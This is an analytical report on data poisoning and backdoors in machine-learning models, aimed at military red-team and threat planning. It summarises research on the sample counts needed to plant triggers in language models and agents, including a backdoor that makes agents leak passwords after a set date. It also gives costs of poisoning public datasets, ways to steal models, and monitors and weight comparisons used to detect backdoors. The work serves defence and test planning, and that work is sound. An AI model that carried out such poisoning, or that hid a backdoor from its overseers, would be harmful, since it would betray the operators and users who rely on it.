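A model with two inputs can show how poisoning works. The first input, x₁, is 1 if a picture shows a truck and −1 if it shows a car. The second, x₂, is 1 if there is a yellow square on the roof and 0 if not. The model computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ until the score is close to 1 for pictures labelled "truck" and −1 for pictures labelled "car".

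1. No clean picture contains a yellow square, so x₂ is always 0. The clean pictures set w₁ to 1 and leave w₂ free to take any value.
2. The attacker adds pictures of trucks with yellow squares and labels them "car". For these pictures x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the score should be −1.
3. Training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, which fits every picture exactly, clean or poisoned. The training error is zero, so nothing warns the engineers.
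4. In use, an ordinary truck scores 1. A truck with a yellow square scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the model calls it a car.

An accuracy test uses clean pictures, in which x₂ is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the result. Even if five pictures in a test set of 10,000 contained a yellow square on a truck, accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points.

In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, so the poison disturbs ordinary answers a little. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated the effect exactly for a simple model. In that model, the loss of ordinary accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so a share ten times smaller does about a hundred times less damage.

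They also calculated how strong the trigger must be for a single artificial neuron. An attacker who cuts the poisoned share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times stronger if the model's internal features are fixed, but only about three times stronger if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do. Experiments on small image datasets also showed that feature learning helps the attacker.

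The model also has to connect the attacker's answer to the trigger rather than to something else in the poisoned pictures, and clean data can help with this. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model answered "7" 9.8 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 60.5 per cent when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data. This is probably because either the digit's shape or the patch could explain the label in the poisoned pictures, and the clean pictures rule out the shape.

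Inspecting data one batch at a time can miss poisoning. An engineer who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone may find nothing wrong, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

### How much data the attacker must control

Recent work suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. For years researchers stated the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of that data, which made large models look safe, since a tenth of a per cent of a huge dataset is still more text than most attackers could plant.

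In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could get corrupted examples into a public dataset. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain controls the pictures at those addresses. They found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01 per cent (roughly 40,000) of the about 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M.

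The researchers tested the attack on a private copy of the dataset and left the public one unchanged. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a picture of their choice 60 per cent of the time. They had no control over the captions, so an attacker doesn't always need to change the labels. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method on two of the datasets and found none, though their search dates from about 2022.

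The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

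The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

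The study has two important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic describes the results as applying to simple, low-stakes backdoors. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. When they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the fixed number of poisoned examples but suggests that it depends on the behaviour being planted. The researchers planted a backdoor in AI agents that made them send the user's passwords to an outsider once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data. With about 1,000 or more, it usually did. Near the boundary the outcome depended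 partly on chance, and four runs that differed only in their random starting numbers had attack success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent.

It is less clear whether a backdoor survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the text used to train a four-billion-parameter model, then trained it to act as an agent using only clean data. The trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name. In 92.7 per cent of test requests that contained it, the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 8 per cent, which matters if a vehicle will pass the sensor only once.

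The researchers also used far more than 250 poisoned documents. By their figures, 0.1 per cent was about half a million. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. That result came from a single training run and used a rarer trigger that had been weaker from the start.

Other results favour the defender:

- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted in an earlier stage.
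- Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that only 0.13 per cent of attempts to plant text in web comments would survive the developers' collection and filtering. Getting 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automation but hard to hide. Later clean training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models.
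- *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that backdoors in a model that reads pictures and text failed completely when 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned.

The last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. In a dataset of 20,000 pictures, 0.1 per cent is only 20, which may be too few.

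A few hundred examples can therefore plant a simple flaw, but a harmful behaviour that survives a full product pipeline probably takes many more. These numbers are at best a rough guide for weapons, since most come from language models. In a military dataset of 20,000 vehicle pictures, 250 poisoned ones would make up 1.25 per cent, so a person checking the data has a fair chance of seeing some.

### Where the poison can get in

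The attacker needs a place to put the poison as well as enough of it. The places differ mostly in the access they demand.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Work involved | What the attacker can't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | An internet connection and a small budget | Little for a few hundred items, more if filters remove most of them | Whether the contractor uses the data |
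| Open pretrained model | An account on a model-sharing site | Training a model that people will want | Whether the contractor chooses it, and how much retraining follows |
| Labelling contractor | A job there, or an employee's login | Entering wrong labels | Which pictures arrive, and who checks the labels |
| Closed military dataset | A security clearance, or a way into a protected network | Changing labels or files | Access logs and later audits |
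| Data collected in the field | Control of what the army's sensors see | Paint, decoys and patience | The labels, and which footage the analysts keep |

**Public web data** is the easiest for an attacker to reach, but the hardest to use against a particular system. Carlini and colleagues assumed a relatively unskilled attacker with little money. But the attacker doesn't know which contractor will download the poisoned pictures, or whether a system for recognising tanks will use them. The effect also has to last through the contractor's own training on military pictures. Dataset owners can block the expired-website attack by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every picture, which no longer matches if the picture is changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this check.

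**An open pretrained model** gives the attacker much more control, because the attacker is its publisher. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep the poisoned share small to avoid alerting the builder, while a malicious builder can poison any share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues studied this case. Their agents sent out the passwords in at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests, and at the standard setting their replies to users never mentioned it. The agents also scored about as well on benchmarks as versions trained the same way without poison.

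An attacker who publishes a poisoned model needs the skill to make it good enough that people will download it. The attacker also needs luck, because a contractor who starts from a public model may choose a different one or retrain it heavily.

**A labelling contractor** employs people to draw boxes around vehicles and label them. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for poison, but note that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of web poisoning. An employee could poison the data without any computing skill, for example by labelling every truck with a certain kind of tarpaulin as a car. The tarpaulin would then become the trigger.

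Spot checks are a good defence here. Suppose an employee labels 2,000 pictures, mislabels 100 of them on purpose and gets another 40 wrong by accident. A supervisor who checks a random 10 per cent would expect to find about ten deliberate errors and four accidental ones. An attentive supervisor should notice that most of the errors involve tarpaulins.

Poisoning **a closed military dataset** takes no more technical skill than the labelling job. Changing 250 labels in a file takes an afternoon, but to reach the file, a foreign intelligence service may have to spend years recruiting somebody with a clearance, or break into a classified network. The technique is of low difficulty by Gilmore's definition, yet the operation may be among the hardest in the table. An attacker who publishes an open model has the most technical work to do but faces almost no barrier to access. A red team that records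 only the difficulty of the technique would misjudge both cases.

An enemy can poison **data collected in the field** without access to any computer. Armies want to retrain their models on recent pictures of enemy vehicles, and the enemy decides what those vehicles look like. The army's own analysts will label the tanks correctly, but the enemy can still create a misleading pattern. If every tank in view carries a white stripe for a year, and few other vehicles do, the retrained model may rely on the stripe. The enemy could then paint over the stripes before an attack, and the model might miss the tanks. Decoys could also work if analysts label plywood tanks as real ones.

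Poisoning an opponent's model through field data is difficult. Carlini and colleagues poisoned training data without controlling the captions, but they could replace whole pictures, while an army can only change the scene. The army also has to guess whether and when the other side will retrain, and it would be marking its own tanks for a year in the meantime. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), issued with the NSA, CISA and the FBI, treats poisoned data and data drift, the ordinary change of data over time, as separate risks. In field data, a new paint scheme could be either, so an analyst may never be sure that it was an attack.

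### The timing problem

By the time of the adversarial assessment, the model's weights are normally fixed. Suppose a contractor closes its dataset in January, trains the model by March, and hands it over for an operational test in October. An enemy who wanted to poison the data would have had to act by January, nine months before the red team arrived. The red team can attack a password or a radio link during the test as an enemy would, but it can't poison data after the model has been trained on it.

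The chance of harm has three parts:

P(mission effect) = P(poison enters) × P(flaw | poison enters) × P(mission effect | flaw)

If the parts are 10, 50 and 80 per cent, their product is 4 per cent. The agency can portray the attack in three ways, and each measures a different amount of that product.

| Method | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The red team poisons the data during development | All three parts, but usually from one attempt | Cost, permission, and the risk of fielding the flawed model |
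| Engineers give the test unit a model with a known backdoor | Only the effect of the flaw on the mission | No evidence of how hard it is to get poison in |
| Controllers simulate the wrong answers | Only part of the effect on the mission | Investigators find nothing wrong with the model |

Planting a flaw early is the most realistic method, and it shows whether the contractor's checks catch the poison, which is probably the most useful thing to learn. But the red team would have to start before January, and the agency may not have written the test plan by then, so the programme's master plan would need to provide for the attack. A red team's authority to attack military networks doesn't obviously extend to a commercial labelling company. The contractor would also have to train a second, clean model for real use, and someone would have to make sure the poisoned one never reached a weapon.

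A prepared model is cheaper and fits the schedule. Engineers train two versions that differ only in the poisoned examples, and each group of crews uses one without knowing which. The opposing force puts yellow squares on its trucks, and observers compare how many trucks each group finds and how long the crews take to distrust the labels. The engineers chose the backdoor and can make sure it works, which a real attacker can't. As with borrowed credentials, a severe result therefore doesn't show how likely the attack is.

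Simulation works like a white card. A controller can make the truck's label disappear from the operators' screens whenever a marked vehicle comes into view. This realistically tests the operators' reactions but not the defenders' investigation, because an engineer who examines the model will find no flaw in it.

None of these methods reveals a backdoor that a real enemy has already planted. The red team doesn't know the trigger, and the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited. Some triggers can't occur during a normal test. If a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* activates on a date in 2029, an assessment in 2027 will miss it unless the testers move the clock forward.

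This search fits better in the cooperative assessment, because the programme can hand over the weights and the training recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues used this access to find their backdoors in two ways. They sampled the model's answers with far more randomness than usual, which sometimes made the hidden behaviour appear without its trigger. They also trained a clean model by the same recipe and compared the two models' weights. Separately, they built a monitor that checks an agent's actions as it works. It caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones, but all the malicious actions were the same command. These methods suit language models that act through software, and a vehicle detector would need different ones.

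The search also has to continue after the test. If the army retrains a model every few months on new footage, an enemy gets a new chance to poison it each time, and the assessment covers only the version that the crews used. When OPTEVFOR's staff ask whether a change has opened a new route of attack, they should count a new batch of training data as a change, even if the code is the same.

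## Placing attackers of machine-learning components on the threat scale

The Joint Staff wrote its five threat levels to describe people who break into networks. Pentagon policy now also requires tests against people who deceive, copy or corrupt a machine-learning model, but the main manual on the subject lists these attacks without assigning levels to the attackers. A planner who wants to rate such an attacker "moderate" or "advanced" has to judge whether the scale fits.

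### What test policy requires

The Department of Defense's 2024 survivability manual lists AI-based threats among the dangers to a system. It also has a table of newer places where a system can be attacked, with one row for "AI, Machine Learning, and Big Data Applications". Under that row, testers should consider attacks on AI and data, such as poisoning, and whether an attacker could alter the system's analytics. Under a separate row on defence contractors, testers should monitor breaches at the companies and assess the risk that data about the system leaks out. Theft of a model from its manufacturer would belong in that row. Neither row mentions a threat level.

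The manual also has testers try every starting condition that applies to the system, and it lists three: no access, both physical and virtual access, and virtual access alone. It omits, perhaps by oversight, the nearsider, who has physical access but no account. Someone who paints a pattern on a truck's roof and a hacker on the internet would both count as having no access, although they can do very different things to a model.

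In February 2025 the testing office added a checklist question to its interim guidebook asking whether the test plan covers AI or machine learning. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems, has stricter requirements. (Live-fire tests expose a system to real weapons and other threats.) Survivability tests of these systems must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and testers must consider the data, the model and the sensors as possible targets. The manual's procedures do not include a scale of attacker levels.

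The manual concentrates on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers an aircraft's vehicle recogniser but not a planning assistant built on a language model.

Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving specific information or features from data using AI techniques. That describes an ordinary use of AI, not model theft, so a tester who followed the glossary literally could mark "extraction" as tested without trying to copy anything. The definition of "interrogation", querying an AI system to obtain information or responses, is closer to model theft. Since "extraction" appears in a list of attacks, the drafters presumably meant copying the model or getting secrets out of it.

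The definition of poisoning is more useful because it includes corrupting validation and test data. An attacker who can change the test pictures as well as the training pictures can hide a flaw from the contractor's own checks. The manual partly addresses this with an independent test dataset that testers never share with the developers.

Service and developmental guidance covers this subject in less detail. None of the questions that OPTEVFOR's handbook suggests for scoping a cyber test mentions machine learning, though the handbook describes its list as incomplete. The closest questions are about new attack paths and attack surfaces that don't use internet protocols. For developmental testing, Standard's 2025 outline of the cyber testing guidebook listed an appendix on AI-enabled systems. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) cites version 3.1 of that guidebook, so the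 department has presumably finished it. If the department has published an official match between threat levels and attackers of models, it is most likely in that appendix.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on models by the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, and control over its data and inputs. MITRE's ATLAS, the AI counterpart of ATT&CK, catalogues attack techniques. Neither ranks attackers, but NIST's taxonomy includes the attacker's knowledge and control, which the Joint Staff's wording leaves out.

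### Whether higher levels include every lower ability

The easiest approach would be to apply the five levels unchanged to attacks on models. This would work if each level had all the abilities of the levels below it, if the attacks could be ranked in a single order by cost, and if certified red teams could portray the attackers.

As in network attacks, a higher level includes the abilities of the lower ones only if the attackers share a starting position. Attacks on models can also start from positions that hackers rarely hold. A tank company with no computers controls how its tanks look to a passing drone, and a temporary worker at a labelling firm chooses which objects are labelled as trucks in the training data. A skilled hacker in another country can do neither directly.

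The best reply is that the attacker in a war is a whole state. The Department of War expects insider, supply-chain, network and radio attacks in a full-scale conflict with a nation-state, and thinks an enemy could coordinate them with weapons and electronic warfare. A state has hackers, laboratories and tank companies, so it can do whatever each of them can do. At the upper levels, then, an attacker can again do everything that attackers at lower levels can.

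The combination can also do more than its parts. Suppose a roof pattern designed on a public surrogate model hides a truck 30 per cent of the time, and one designed on the stolen weights hides it 90 per cent of the time. If the state's hackers have a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights in time, the truck's overall chance of staying hidden is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The hackers have raised the figure from 30 to 54 per cent without touching the aircraft. Network intrusion can give attackers knowledge of the model, so the skill that the Joint Staff grades matters even when the attack itself uses paint.

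I accept this reply as a description of what a state could do, but I have two reservations about using it in a test. First, the parts of the state that need to cooperate may not want to. An intelligence service that has stolen the weights has a reason to hide the theft, and 500 trucks with the same odd pattern on their roofs would reveal it. Second, a red team usually portrays only the hackers. If nobody plays the painters or the labeller, a test against an advanced attacker doesn't cover the weaker attackers the state is supposed to include.

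### Whether cost ranks the attacks

Attacks on models seem to break an assumption behind the Defense Science Board's pyramid, that harder attacks cost more and so an attacker's budget roughly determines its rank. Someone can change 250 labels in an afternoon, and control of thousands of pictures in a public dataset cost $60 a year, yet either could damage a model that cost millions of dollars to build.

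One defense of the scale is that these prices leave out most of the operation, such as the years of recruiting that may come before an afternoon's attack. When planners include the cost of access and knowledge, attacks on well-guarded models are expensive again, much as attacks on networks are, so a good part of the ranking still holds.

This repair is only partial, because the cost of an attack also depends on the attacker. For example, an attacker could hide trucks from an aircraft with a roof pattern designed by experimenting on a working camera unit from a crashed aircraft, or an employee of the labelling firm could label every truck that has a grey tarpaulin as a car. For an army that already has the camera unit, the pattern might cost $50,000 in laboratory time and paint, while recruiting the right employee might cost $500,000. An employee with a grudge can add the false labels for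 nothing but can't produce the pattern. The cheaper attack is different for each attacker, so no single list of prices can be right for both.

Luck also changes how much effort an attacker needs, since an enemy who finds an intact aircraft in a field already has what another state would have to steal.

### Whether certified red teams can portray these attackers

There is little public evidence on red teams' machine-learning skills, and what exists is not encouraging. The testing office was only beginning to prepare teams for this work in 2023. NSA certification is also weak evidence of these skills, because the manual behind it dates from 2013, the year researchers first worked out how to compute adversarial examples.

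DoD Manual 5000.101 requires AI experts in the working group that plans and coordinates a programme's tests, but not on the red team.

The gap is arguably easy to close. Ready-made software does much of the mathematics. Under the same manual, the programme manager must give test organisations the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers help write contracts that secure access to the trained weights and the developer's computing environment. With that access, two or three engineers could produce convincing evasion attacks on digital images while the regular team handled the network. The engineers could also copy the model by querying it.

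The argument for hiring engineers is persuasive for attacks that happen entirely on a computer, but other attacks have requirements that engineers alone can't meet. A physical pattern also needs painters, the opposing force's vehicles and several flights in different light. Reading the memory of a captured weapon needs a hardware laboratory. Poisoning needs permission to interfere with a commercial supplier's data months before the test.

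Full access to the weights also gives the red team more information than many enemies have. The engineers can correct for this by building one attack with the weights and another without them. The difference between the two results shows how much the mission depends on keeping the weights secret.

If a team reaches the moderate level on the network but only the nascent level against the model, its report should give both levels, because an average would not describe either part of the test accurately.

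### Where each attack falls

The placements in the table are an independent analysis and have no official standing. They apply the Joint Staff's 2022 definitions to the whole operation, including gaining access unless the attacker is an insider who already has it. The last column gives the weakest attacker who could plausibly succeed. The sums of money are rough estimates.

| Attack | Skill | Money | Knowledge of the model | Access | Lowest plausible level |
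|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion with improvised materials | Low | Under $1,000 | None | Control of the scene | Nascent |
| Evasion with a pattern from a public surrogate | Medium | Thousands | The task and a likely type of model | Control of the scene | Limited |
| Evasion by querying an online service | Medium | Under $1,000 | Its answers | An account | Limited |
| Evasion by querying captured equipment | High | Hundreds of thousands | Its behaviour | A working example | Moderate |
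| Evasion with stolen weights | High for the theft, medium for the pattern | The theft, plus thousands | Complete | The weights and control of the scene | Moderate |
| Extraction by querying an online service | Medium | A few dollars to about a million | Its answers | One account or thousands | Limited |
| Extraction by theft from a contractor | High | Hundreds of thousands or more | Where the file is | The contractor's network | Moderate, or advanced if the network is well defended |
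| Extraction from a captured weapon's memory | High | Hundreds of thousands or more | How the memory stores the model | A wreck with its memory intact | Moderate, or advanced if the memory is encrypted |
| Poisoning public data | Low to medium | Under $1,000 | Which dataset the developer will use | An internet connection | Limited |
| Poisoning a public pretrained model | Medium to high | Tens of thousands or more | Which model the contractor will choose | An account on a sharing site | Moderate |
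| Poisoning by a labelling employee | Low | None | The labelling rules | A job | Nascent insider |
| Poisoning a closed military dataset | Low for the change, high for the entry | Years of intelligence work | The dataset's contents | A clearance or a protected network | Advanced |
| Poisoning through field data | Low | Paint, decoys and months of effort | The retraining schedule | Vehicles that the army's sensors see | Moderate |

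Some of these placements are debatable. Poisoning public data needs little skill, but it is rated limited rather than nascent because the attacker has to plan months ahead, while nascent attackers go after whatever is in reach. Poisoning through field data fits the scale badly. The soldiers who do the painting have no cyber skill, and the attack is rated moderate only because they belong to a state's army.

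No row has "extreme" as its lowest level. The Joint Staff's extreme attacker stands out for stealth, but most of these attacks can succeed with little of it. Stealth matters more for how long an attack's success lasts, since an owner who knows about a theft can replace the model.

The ratings also depend on the defences. If a contractor leaves its model on an unprotected server, a nascent attacker can steal it and do much of the evasion work that depends on having it. AI agents that can write and run code will probably lower the entries in the skill column first, but they can't give an attacker a job at the labelling firm or access to a wrecked aircraft.

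### A reconnaissance aircraft with a new model every quarter

Suppose an army flies a small uncrewed aircraft that photographs roads and marks trucks for the artillery. Every quarter the army sends its latest footage to a contractor. A labelling firm draws boxes around the vehicles, and the contractor retrains the aircraft's model, checks it and returns it as a file. Technicians then load the file onto the aircraft from a maintenance laptop. An enemy who wants to move supplies unseen has several ways to attack this process.

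| Attack | Where it begins | Lowest plausible level | How testers can portray it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews cover their trucks with odd loads and tarpaulins | In front of the camera | Nascent | The opposing force does the same during the test |
| Engineers design a roof pattern on a public model | In front of the camera | Limited | Engineers work without the aircraft's weights |
| Hackers copy the model, and engineers design a pattern on it | The contractor's network | Moderate | The red team attacks a replica of the network, and engineers receive the weights |
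| An employee labels trucks with grey tarpaulins as cars | The labelling firm | Nascent insider | Crews fly with a model that engineers have poisoned on purpose |
| A visitor swaps the model file on the maintenance laptop | Beside the aircraft | Moderate | The red team tries it during the test |
| An army paints a stripe on every truck for a year, then removes it | In front of the camera | Moderate | Engineers add striped trucks to a separate training run |

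A system is only as strong as its easiest attack path, so the aircraft's level is nascent if the odd loads work. That rating is correct but doesn't help the artillery commander much, because a tarpaulin might hide one truck in ten, while a pattern made from the stolen weights might hide more than half. The test therefore has to measure the effect of each path separately.

The thieves are in a race with the contractor. A new model arrives every 13 weeks. Suppose the enemy needs seven weeks after that to steal it, design a pattern and paint the trucks. The pattern then matches the current model for the remaining six weeks. If it hides 80 per cent of trucks from the model it was made for and 40 per cent from the next one, the average over a quarter is

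(6 × 80 + 7 × 40) / 13 ≈ 58 per cent.

If the contractor retrained every month, the enemy would never catch up, and the average would fall to about 40 per cent. But each batch of new data also gives an attacker a chance to poison the model, so retraining more often to hinder a thief can help a poisoner. If each retraining has a 5 per cent chance of planting a working backdoor, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, with quarterly retraining and 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent, with monthly retraining. The true increase is probably smaller, since an attacker has less time to get enough bad pictures into each monthly batch.

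The Department of Defense has testers support the ability to return to an earlier version of a fielded model if the current one misbehaves. This is sensible after poisoning, but the enemy may still have trucks with a pattern made to fool the earlier version. Returning to that version to escape a backdoor may make the pattern work again.

Retraining also limits what the test proves. According to the manual, the same training data can produce different models on different runs, and test plans must explain when, how and how often engineers train the model, including during the test. Between assessments, testers can run each new model on a standard set of pictures of patterned trucks, which takes hours and needs no red team. The set will need new pictures as the enemy changes its patterns.

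The number of trucks also matters. Suppose the aircraft finds 34 of 40 plain trucks, 28 of 40 with a pattern made using a public model, and 14 of 40 with a pattern made using the stolen weights. The drop to 14 is too large to be chance. The drop to 28 could well be chance, because with 40 trucks in each group a gap of six would arise by luck about one time in ten. Testers would need roughly 120 trucks in each group, or 120 separate passes, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The passes would have to differ in light, angle and distance to count as independent.

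### A threat description for the test plan

The 2024 survivability manual requires a test plan to describe the threats that the team will portray and, for each technique, the conditions and the aim of the attack. For the aircraft, an adequate description might read like this:

> The attacker is a state with advanced hackers and engineers who can apply published attacks on image models. It wants the artillery to miss its supply trucks during the first two days of an offensive. Its crews can fit paint, panels or loads to their trucks in an hour. It has two burnt wrecks of the aircraft but no working one. It may have stolen last quarter's model from the contractor, but we assume it does not have the current one. Since January it has had an employee at the labelling firm who can mislabel 200 pictures a quarter. The red team will attack the maintenance laptop and the link to the contractor for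 two weeks and will try to avoid detection. Engineers will design one roof pattern on a public model and another on last quarter's weights. They will also train a second copy of the current model with 200 mislabelled pictures, and crews will fly both copies without knowing which is which. Observers will count the trucks found in 120 passes for each condition and record when crews stop trusting the labels. The report will list jamming, recovery of the model from a wreck, and poisoning through field data as untested.

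The phrase "advanced threat" could replace only the words about hackers in the first sentence. Whoever runs the test would still have to decide the rest, and different choices lead to very different results.

| Left open by "advanced threat" | Choice that favours the aircraft | Choice that favours the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Copies of flight plans | Hidden trucks |
| What it knows about the model | Nothing | Last quarter's weights |
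| Where it works | On the network only | On the trucks and at the labelling firm too |
| When it starts | The first day of the test | Before the latest retraining |
| How well it understands machine learning | No engineers on the team | Engineers who can design a pattern |
| Which model it faces | One that the contractor finished the day before | One that resembles the stolen copy |

A test built entirely from the middle column could end with the aircraft finding 34 of 40 trucks, while a test built from the right-hand column could end with it finding 14 or fewer. Both teams could truthfully report that they had portrayed an advanced threat.

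Planners would need the intelligence body that validates the threat to tell them whether the enemy holds any wrecks, whether it has a laboratory that works on image models, and whether anyone has broken into the contractor's network. If that body doesn't know, the plan should mark the entry as an assumption, as the description does with the current model.

A cyber table top can show which details matter. One team carries out a mission on paper while another tries to stop it through cyber attacks. The Department of War calls the method "lightweight" and less expensive than other ways of assessing cyber risk to a mission. For the aircraft, the attacking team should include hackers, somebody who thinks like a truck company commander, and somebody who knows how the labelling firm works. The exercise can reveal early that the attackers' plan needs a poisoned model or 120 truck passes.

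It also has to happen early because of the contractor's schedule. The Department of Defense's guide to cybersecurity risk management for AI systems advises owners to set security objectives as early as possible, because the missions of these systems vary. If the test is in October and the contractor freezes the model's training data at the end of June, planners have to decide by then whether to actually poison the data. The description also needs a new date after each retraining, because the model that the enemy may have stolen is then one version older.
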